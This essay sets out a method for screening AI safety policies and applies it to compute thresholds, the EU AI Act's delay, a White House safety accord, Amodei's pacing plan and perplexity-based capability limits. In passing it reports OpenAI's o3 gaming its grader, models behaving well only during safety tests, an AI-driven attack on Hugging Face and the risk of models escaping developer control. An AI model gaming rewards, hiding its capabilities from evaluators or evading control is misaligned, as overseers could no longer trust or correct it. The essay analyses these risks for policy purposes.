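Suppose a rule that binds for ten years reduces risk by 10 units a year until the technology changes, and then increases it by 5 units a year. A flexible version reduces risk by only 6 units a year, because companies expect exemptions, but officials drop it as soon as it stops working. The binding rule achieves a larger total reduction if the technology changes after six years (40 units to 36), but a smaller one if it changes after five (25 units to 30).

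A rule that expires after five years would achieve 50 units in both cases. Real lawmakers don't know when the technology will change, but they can often impose the duty for a limited term and leave the method open. For example, a law could forbid release without an outside safety test for five years while letting the assessors replace the test whenever they need to.

### Why laws count training compute

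Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. For many language models, a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of words or word fragments in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion fragments, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so needs extra safeguards, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 30 times GPT-3's total.

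Lawmakers chose training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Officials can check the estimate against the number of chips and how long they ran. Training at this scale is also expensive, so the rule doesn't affect most small companies. More compute also generally makes models better at predicting text. But Kolt and colleagues point out that particular abilities remain hard to predict and can seem to appear suddenly, so compute is a better guide to general quality than to a specific danger.

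Better algorithms weaken the threshold. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, a developer in December 2026 would need about 9 × 10²³ operations to match a model that took 10²⁵ in August 2024, when the AI Act came into force. The researchers' range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the reduction could be anything from fourfold to almost fiftyfold.

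As training compute grows, the threshold also covers more models that are no longer exceptional. Kolt and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year from 2010 to 2024. At 4.5 times a year, a developer using a tenth as much compute as the leaders would cross the threshold about 18 months after them. A fixed threshold can therefore miss small dangerous models while burdening larger ones that pose little danger.

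A training threshold also doesn't account for heavier computation at use. A model can often solve harder problems if it takes more steps or makes many attempts. Kolt and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25 per cent of a difficult mathematics benchmark, compared with 2 per cent for earlier models. Some of that gain came from better training, so the figures don't isolate the effect of computation at use. The threshold also ignores how many copies of a model run together, although the attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents.

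The EU can respond without rewriting the whole law. The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. They have three months to do so, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it is safe. In California, a state department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature has to make any change.

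Kolt and colleagues found that none of the AI frameworks they compared, including the AI Act, specifies what information would lead officials to change it. They think this may be an advantage, since nobody can foresee every situation. But officials who never have to respond to particular evidence can keep postponing a decision. They could combine discretion with a deadline, as London does with its flood defences.

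### The Thames Estuary plan

An adaptation pathway is a sequence of actions in which later steps depend on what people observe along the way. *Thames Estuary 2100* (Environment Agency, 2016) describes such a plan for protecting London from tidal floods. The plan is based on a sea-level rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but can be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 metres.

According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency and its partners maintain the existing defences and plan their replacements until 2035. They then raise the defences, and by 2040 they must decide what to do about the Thames Barrier, the row of steel gates that closes the river against high tides. The chosen option must be working by 2070. Meanwhile the agency monitors sea level, the condition of the defences, and the number of people and homes at risk. It reviews these indicators every five years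 and updates the plan every ten.

In the first full update, the Environment Agency brought the decision about the barrier forward from 2050 to 2040, and upgrades to the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050 (*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*). The agency originally favoured two options for the barrier, but it now keeps all the options open because their costs and benefits have become more similar.

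Frequent closures of the barrier are another warning sign, because they wear out the gates and leave less time for maintenance. The agency's limit is 50 closures a year. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier’s extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014) reports that the barrier first exceeded this limit in the very wet winter of 2013–14. One wet winter doesn't show that the barrier is wearing out early, but closures are expected to reach 50 a year by 2035, according to a Financial Times report cited by Greenwich Wire (2026).

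A pathway works only if the warning comes early enough to finish the next step, and the present timetable may already be too slow. IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* reports that officials told the Financial Times London will need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060, not in 2070. The plan allows 30 years between the decision and the new barrier. If all 30 are needed, the decision is due between 2020 and 2030, and the 2040 deadline is at least ten years late. Some of that time may be slack, and the agency says it is assessing its options.

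### A review plan for a compute threshold

The EU could review its compute threshold in a similar way. The AI Act already has a panel of independent scientific experts who can warn the Commission about dangerous models. The panel could publish its first review on 1 June 2027 and another every six months. The triggers below are illustrative.

| Indicator | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities of models below the threshold | A model reaches a test score at which larger models needed extra safeguards | Designate that model and start lowering the threshold |
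| Compute needed to match a fixed reference model | It falls to half its level when the Commission last set the threshold | Start lowering the threshold |
| Effect of heavier computation at use | Ten times the usual amount brings a smaller model up to the dangerous score | Designate that model and test others with the largest computing budget a customer could buy |
| Larger models without dangerous abilities | They make up 80 per cent of models above the threshold in two reviews running | Reduce duties for models well behind the leaders |

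The Commission would have 60 days to start the listed action or publish its reasons for refusing. If the panel missed a review, the existing duties would stay in force, so nobody could weaken the law by delaying the report.

The new threshold has to allow for the time an amendment takes. If an amendment takes a year, and the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, that ability will need only about 35 per cent as much compute when the threshold takes effect (2^(−12/8) ≈ 0.35). To catch models as dangerous as today's, the threshold therefore has to be about a third of the compute those models need now.

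AI companies could manipulate these indicators, for example by keeping a capable model private or stopping training just below the threshold. So the panel would need access to unreleased models and reports of real incidents, as well as test scores.

### When lawmakers revise a rule downwards

A rule that lawmakers can easily update is also easy to weaken. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment to the AI Act postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before many of these duties were due to start. They will now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

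The case for delay was reasonable because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Without them, companies might have produced a lot of paperwork with little effect on safety. The Commission had first proposed starting the duties once standards were available, with the two later dates as final deadlines. The same amendment strengthened the law by banning apps that make fake nude images of people.

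But the delay left job applicants and borrowers without the new protections for another 16 months. It also penalised companies that had prepared on time, which Barnett and O'Neill thought was one way a project could reduce the incentive to adapt. Other companies may now expect a further delay and prepare less. Nobody has measured whether the postponement caused more harm than rushed compliance would have.

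A law can make its rules harder to weaken without freezing them. For example, it could let officials tighten a rule in response to new evidence, with the change lapsing after six months unless legislators confirmed it. Before loosening a rule, officials would have to publish an independent reviewer's opinion. Unnecessary duties would tend to accumulate under this arrangement, so the review plan also needs a trigger for reducing them.

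### What the same effort could buy

A measure can reduce risk and still be a poor choice if the same money would reduce risk more elsewhere. Suppose a government can spend $50 million a year on enforcing an AI rule, which would prevent ten serious incidents, or on backup systems for hospitals, which would prevent fifteen. Choosing enforcement would result in five more incidents than choosing the backup systems.

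Comparing a measure with an alternative is fair only if the money could go to that alternative. If the government repeals a rule that costs a company $50 million a year, the company will probably spend the savings on its products rather than on hospitals. A screener should therefore ask what each person or organisation would do with its own resources.

Skilled staff may be scarcer than money. Ten evaluators can do 120 months of work a year. If a compute threshold covers 60 models, each model gets two of those months. If the evaluators test only the five most dangerous models, each gets 24. The longer tests might find problems that a quick test would miss, but the evaluators would have to know which five models to choose.

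Political attention is the hardest to compare. A legislature may have time for only one major AI law in several years, and a weak law can let politicians claim they have dealt with the problem. But a weak law can also create an agency that later legislators strengthen. A screener can at least list the bills that would lose time and ask their sponsors how likely each is to pass.

### Is societal resilience the most neglected defence?

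Societal resilience is the ability to limit damage from AI and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it "the most neglected component" of defences against AI risk. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think aligning models and stopping their spread will be enough. They also argue that AI's effects depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. They say many of the industry's leaders and strongest critics pay too little attention to this.

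Concern about infrastructure supports part of the argument. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Many resilience measures are also no-regret measures. For example, a power company that can run its network by hand is better prepared for both storms and cyberattacks. However, Magnan and colleagues cite a warning that preparing for one hazard can leave people less able to deal with others. A backup that works in any computer failure may therefore be worth more than a defence against one kind of AI attack.

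The claim that resilience is the most neglected defence is harder to assess. Kapoor and colleagues make it while announcing a research organisation that will study resilience, and they don't compare spending. Governments and companies already spend far more on ordinary cybersecurity and public health than on AI alignment. Resilience looks neglected only if most of that spending doesn't count as resilience, perhaps because it doesn't prepare for advanced AI.

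Their view that institutions adapt slowly also creates a difficulty for their proposal, because institutions would then be slow to build defences too. A criminal, meanwhile, can use a new model the day it comes out. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, which suggests that AI could not yet do open-ended research on its own. That may leave more time to prepare, but they plan to repeat the test because models keep improving.

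Rapid reform is also risky, because organisations that redesign themselves quickly may break controls they later wish they had kept, as Neely (2026) acknowledges in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*. Neely argues, however, that doing nothing isn't neutral, because people will use the new tools anyway. Strong defences could also encourage developers to move faster, a worry Cappelen and colleagues raised about mitigation in general.

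The most serious objection concerns harms society could not recover from. Hospital backups would save lives during a cyberattack but would do little against an AI system, or a small group using one, that had already taken control of the state. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens argues that governance and alignment research are both urgent. Kapoor and colleagues don't propose abandoning alignment, so the practical disagreement is about where to put additional money and people. Their case is strongest for misuse and accidents that institutions survive, and much weaker for loss of control.

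## Combining the answers: three current proposals screened

After answering all six questions, a screener still has to decide whether to adopt the measure. A workable rule is to revise the measure first if it would cause severe, irreversible harm, so that it no longer does, and otherwise to weigh its benefits against its harms.

For each question, the screener compares the measure with a realistic alternative and gives it a score:

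| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | No sign of this harm, or the measure reduces it |
| 3 | A small harm, or one that is easy to put right |
| 2 | A substantial harm that people could recover from, or evidence that points both ways |
| 1 | A plausible route to a severe harm that nobody could reverse |

The screener also records the evidence and a confidence level. Confidence is high when the evidence comes from similar AI measures or the answer is true by definition, medium when the evidence comes from close comparisons such as pollution audits, and low when the answer rests on a forecast, a model or an argument.

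The decision then takes three steps:

1. If any answer scores 1, the sponsors have to close that route to severe harm before anyone adopts the measure.
2. If no answer scores 1, the screener estimates how much risk the measure removes and recommends it if that outweighs the harms.
3. The screener also scores doing nothing. If that gets a 1 too, the sponsors have a deadline for the repair, and once it passes the screener recommends whichever option carries less risk.

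The second step is necessary because the six questions cover only harms, so a measure with no effect would score well. A score of 1 also requires a route to harm that someone can describe step by step, with some evidence for each step. Otherwise opponents could block any measure by imagining a catastrophe. A low-confidence 1 still counts, but the first response should be to look for better evidence.

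### Why an average misleads

Suppose a measure scores 4 on five questions and 1 on the sixth, because it could let one person take over a state. It averages 3.5 ((5 × 4 + 1) ÷ 6). A measure with a small, repairable harm under every question averages 3, so a screener who ranked measures by average would prefer the first.

An average makes sense when a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another. Reckien and colleagues average six criteria to compare broad kinds of climate adaptation, but with AI safety measures, five good answers can't make up for a permanent dictatorship. Averages are also easy to manipulate. If the sponsor splits a question that scored 4 into two, the average rises to 3.57 although the measure hasn't changed.

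The repair rule can itself increase risk, because the original danger continues while the sponsors work on the repair. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, spread evenly over the next 24 months, but would raise the chance of some other catastrophe by half a point. If a government adopts it now, total risk falls by 4.5 points. If the government waits t months for a version without the added harm, risk falls by 5 × (1 − t ÷ 24) points. Waiting is therefore better only if the repair takes less than 2.4 months. A six-month repair would leave risk 0.75 points higher than immediate adoption would, so the third step includes a deadline.

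### The scores

Three proposals from late 2026 show how the rule works. In September, six companies signed a White House accord on safety teams and outside audits. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text.

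The table compares each proposal with doing nothing, which means adding no new measure to existing laws and company policies. It compares doing nothing itself with a repaired version of Amodei's plan. The scores are judgments, and another screener could defend different ones.

| Question | White House accord | Amodei's plan | Perplexity limits | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increases the danger itself? | 3, medium: more tests of dangerous abilities, which can go wrong | 3, low: more outsiders with access to secret models | 2, low: pushes companies towards riskier training | 1, low: nothing limits how fast AI builds better AI |
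| More risk-taking? | 2, low: a good audit may justify an earlier release | 3, low: companies may treat the end of the wait as permission | 2, low: companies may use the whole allowance | 4, high: no new protection to rely on |
| False assurance? | 2, medium: working controls may still be too weak | 3, medium: evaluators inside a company see more | 1, medium: a dangerous model can stay under the limit | 3, medium: companies still vouch for themselves |
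| Displacement? | 4, medium: duties too light to drive anyone away | 2, medium: foreign developers need not wait | 2, medium: ability comes from later training instead | 4, high: no new rule to escape |
| Concentrates power? | 3, low: six companies set the standards | 1, low: one official might halt some companies and spare others | 3, low: leading companies set limits for newcomers | 2, low: few checks on a company that pulls far ahead |
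| Hard to reverse, or crowds out better measures? | 2, low: may take the place of a law | 2, low: the number of days may become outdated | 3, medium: limits can change, but the yardstick may stick | 2, medium: nobody can recall an open-weight model |
| Average | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Doing nothing ties with the accord for the highest average score. Under the repair rule, the accord can go ahead if its benefits outweigh its harms, and the other two proposals each need one repair first. Doing nothing also has a score of 1, so it can't be the default while the sponsors make those repairs.

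### Outside audits under the White House accord

The accord is two pages long. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
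2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

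The companies agreed on the first deadlines at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, but faces no penalty if it misses the date. *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026) adds that a plan for technical controls on cyber and biological risks is due by then, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January.

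The accord has some strengths. Its controls apply during training, so they cover unreleased models like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. It also gives outsiders a regular role at companies that could otherwise keep them out.

Its weakest answer concerns false assurance. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, auditors should assess whether controls "are operating as intended". A filter can operate as intended and still be too weak for the model it guards. Companies will also hire their auditors about a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have only the company's own intentions to judge the controls against. And each company hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did when auditors were reporting false pollution figures.

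The board committees may be less independent than they sound. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes that elect Meta's board. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, he told the White House gathering that people need to be able to trust AI to do what it is meant to do. That is a reasonable aim, but an audit that reassures the public before anyone knows whether the controls are strong enough would make people less careful without making the models safer.

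The accord also sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. Extra safety work would still help somewhat. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, making every company raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent, even though the companies keep racing.

The most useful redesign would have auditors judge whether the controls are adequate for what the model can do, then publish their conclusions and a list of anything the company didn't let them see. This would probably raise the score for false assurance to 3.

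Reasonable screeners would disagree most about whether the accord crowds out a law. In June, members of Congress from both parties released a bill that would require audits of leading developers twice a year. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the bill would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A screener who thinks Congress could still mandate audits may see the accord as an excuse for delay. One who expects Congress to pass nothing should score the accord higher, because it gives auditors practice and includes a statement that turning its commitments into law may eventually make sense.

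### Amodei's legislative plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases the proposed law on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The government could block training it considers too dangerous. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of this wait, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

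Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first, and partly because he thinks developers can build it safely. But he wants companies to slow down enough to do so. Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, gives a reason a wait might help. He argues that when people did most of the research, they worked slowly enough to leave gaps between new models. Researchers used that time to test the models, and everyone else used it to improve their defences. As AI takes over the research, those gaps shrink.

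A fixed wait slows fast progress more than slow progress. If a company takes 180 days to build each new model, a 90-day wait makes the cycle 50 per cent longer. If AI has cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. The slowdown would be smaller if the company kept working with its older model during the wait, as it could. A company might also try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as a "much stronger" model, so the law should count the total improvement since the last wait.

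The plan's only score of 1 concerns the power to block training. Amodei calls the plan an early outline, and Congress would decide who holds that power. If a single official held it, a president could halt companies that refused to cooperate and let a friendly one continue. That company might then gain a large enough lead to help a small group take over the state. Confidence in this score is low because no American government has had such a power over AI. But presidents have kept other emergency powers in force for decades, so a screener shouldn't assume that this one would stay within its original purpose.

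Congress could repair the plan by giving the power to an independent commission whose members serve fixed terms. The commission could stop a training run but not take over the computers. It would have to give written reasons, a court would review each order within days, and the same rules would apply to the government's own AI projects. These changes would raise the score for power to about 3.

Screeners would still disagree about displacement. Foreign developers wouldn't have to wait, and 90 days is about how far Sebastian Raschka calculated the best closed models to be ahead of the best open-weight model. Amodei would respond by seeking coordination with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips. Parekh notes that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed about China and open-source AI all year. Anyone who expects repeated waits to let less careful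 developers take the lead should score the plan lower. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 50 per cent may accept that danger, and might also want a wait well over 90 days.

### Capability limits and perplexity

Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits that would change over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity to measure how capable a model is:

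perplexity = e^(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words or word fragments in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one before seeing it. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct word or fragment a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5.

Perplexity has some advantages over ordinary tests. Developers can measure it early in training, and it continues to fall after models have solved every task in a benchmark. Hammond mentions that the evaluator METR could not measure how well models work on their own on tasks longer than 13 hours. A model that is only predicting text also has less opportunity to recognise a safety test and behave well only during the test.

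Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which is a reason to treat these objections with some caution. However, Kaplan helped lead the 2020 research that showed how predictably a model's text prediction improves with more computing power, so the objections come from someone who takes prediction seriously.

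All three objections seem right. Models gain many of their abilities after learning to predict text, through reinforcement learning and longer computation during use. A perplexity limit restricts neither, and more reinforcement learning could make models behave worse, as when OpenAI's o3 learned to do whatever it thought its grader rewarded. The limit would also be unusually easy to game, because a company would benefit from making its model look less capable than it is. For example, it could leave text resembling the test out of the training data, and the model would then predict the test badly but remain just as skilled at cyberattacks.

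Perplexity is also hard to use as a measure of how far AI exceeds human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than people at predicting the next fragment of text. By that standard, AI passed human ability years ago, so somebody would have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which dangerous ability, and repeat the work as training methods change.

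The limits might also not last long. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) used OpenAI's data to calculate that loss, the logarithm of perplexity, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. At that rate, a limit meant to allow two years of progress at the earlier pace would last about three and a half months. The data also come from tests on OpenAI's own code, which other companies can't use to check their models.

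The proposal's weakest answer is on false assurance. A model could stay under the limit and still be able to escape its developer's control, before the developer had to show the safeguards that crossing the limit requires. The fix is to use perplexity only to trigger the extra requirements, so that nobody could cite a reading below the limit as evidence of safety. A direct test that found dangerous abilities would also trigger them. An outside body would keep the test text secret and examine finished models, including the effect of reinforcement learning. With these changes, the proposal would probably score 3 on false assurance.

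Even after the repair, screeners could disagree about whether to adopt the limits soon. Someone who expects AI progress to speed up sharply in 2027 might accept a crude measure that companies can agree on within months. Others might fear that once companies agree on a number, they will stop negotiating about anything harder to count.

### Doing nothing

The main argument against doing nothing is that companies may soon let AI do most of the research that produces better AI. Hammond pointed out in August that no law explicitly prohibits a company from letting this process run indefinitely and releasing whatever results. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that even Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, finds it hard to imagine people staying in control of such a process if nothing constrains it.

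The chance that this ends in catastrophe remains a matter of judgment, so the score of 1 has low confidence. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by thezvi, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 per cent, but adds that his estimate changes from day to day.

If governments do nothing, the public depends largely on what companies have already promised. Senator Sanders lists three such promises in the August letter that thezvi quotes. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. In 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model with a critical risk that it couldn't mitigate, and OpenAI promised to halt development of a critically capable model until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders argued that it was time to keep these promises. OpenAI locked down its Astra model after invoking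 its critical threshold, but thezvi notes that Altman still intended to release it soon. So the promises had some effect, though each company decided for itself when it had done enough.

The case for doing nothing is stronger for anyone who expects slower progress, because they would have more time to see how existing rules work and could avoid creating a power that a government might abuse. According to thezvi, most sincere disagreements about AI policy stem from different expectations about the pace of progress. A screener who expects AI to remain a tool that people can easily correct could reasonably change the 1 to a 3, and doing nothing would then have no score that needs repair.

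### How screening itself goes wrong

People tend to judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from a failure to act. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron showed this in 1990 by asking people about an imaginary vaccine that could itself kill a child. Many were reluctant to use it even when the disease was more likely to kill the child than the vaccine was. A screener who imagines being blamed for a bad AI law, but not for a missing one, may make the same mistake. Scoring the option of doing nothing helps only if the screener looks as hard for evidence against it as for evidence against the measure. A time limit on screening also helps, because screening that never ends has the same effect as deciding to do nothing.

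The averages in the table imply more precision than the scores support. Changing one answer by one point moves an average by 0.17, so two such changes would erase the difference between the accord and Amodei's plan. Two screeners working separately will often disagree by that much. A better report would publish both sets of scores, explain where they differ, and leave out the averages. Each screener should also write down what would change a score. For example, the accord's score for false assurance should rise if an auditor publishes a serious criticism and the company delays a release because of it.

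People who oppose a measure for other reasons can also misuse screening, by screening only the proposals they dislike or asking only the questions that produce bad answers. Supporters can misuse it too, by choosing a friendly screener and advertising the result. A fair test is to ask critics to answer the same six questions about the policy they prefer, and to say whether they would support the measure if its sponsors fixed the harm the critics identified.

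### The perversity argument

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman used the term "perversity thesis" for the argument that a reform worsens the condition it was meant to improve. He found this argument in two centuries of attacks on the French Revolution, the right to vote and the welfare state. In early nineteenth-century England, for example, critics claimed that poor relief caused poverty by discouraging work. Their argument helped produce the Poor Law of 1834, which made many poor people's lives worse. More than a century later, the economist Mark Blaug re-examined the survey from the official inquiry behind the law and found little support for the inquiry's conclusions.

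Hirschman thought perverse effects do occur, but much less often than people claim. He also contrasted the perversity thesis with the futility thesis, which holds that reforms change nothing. Opponents of AI rules sometimes use both, saying that a wait would be useless because developers would evade it, and also that it would give China the lead. Those claims are compatible only if American companies obey the wait and Chinese ones gain from it, so opponents who make both have to explain who would slow down and who wouldn't.

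Dismissing a warning because it fits Hirschman's pattern would be just as careless. Seawalls in Fiji did leave nearby residents more exposed, and OpenAI's safety test did lead to an attack on another company. Hirschman also criticised reformers who insist that only immediate action can prevent disaster. He recommended considering the dangers of both action and inaction, and admitting that nobody can be certain about either. For AI, this means requiring equally good evidence for the claim that a law will backfire and the claim that catastrophe will follow without it.

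### The charge of regulatory capture

Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". If Sacks is right, the law would mainly protect Anthropic from competitors.

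The charge has some merit. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and observes a 14-day wait, so complying with a law based on its own practices would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. People who have worked at Anthropic would also be well qualified to write the tests.

But the wait would most affect whichever company has the strongest model, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. A company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is harmful, any more than a seat belt manufacturer's support for seat belt laws shows that belts don't work. Sacks's objection applies at least as well to the accord his president signed, under which the six companies meet to set standards. Congress could test the charge by exempting small developers, giving an independent body control of the tests, and barring that body's staff from working for the companies they assess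 for some years after they leave. If Anthropic opposed those changes, Sacks would have a much stronger case.
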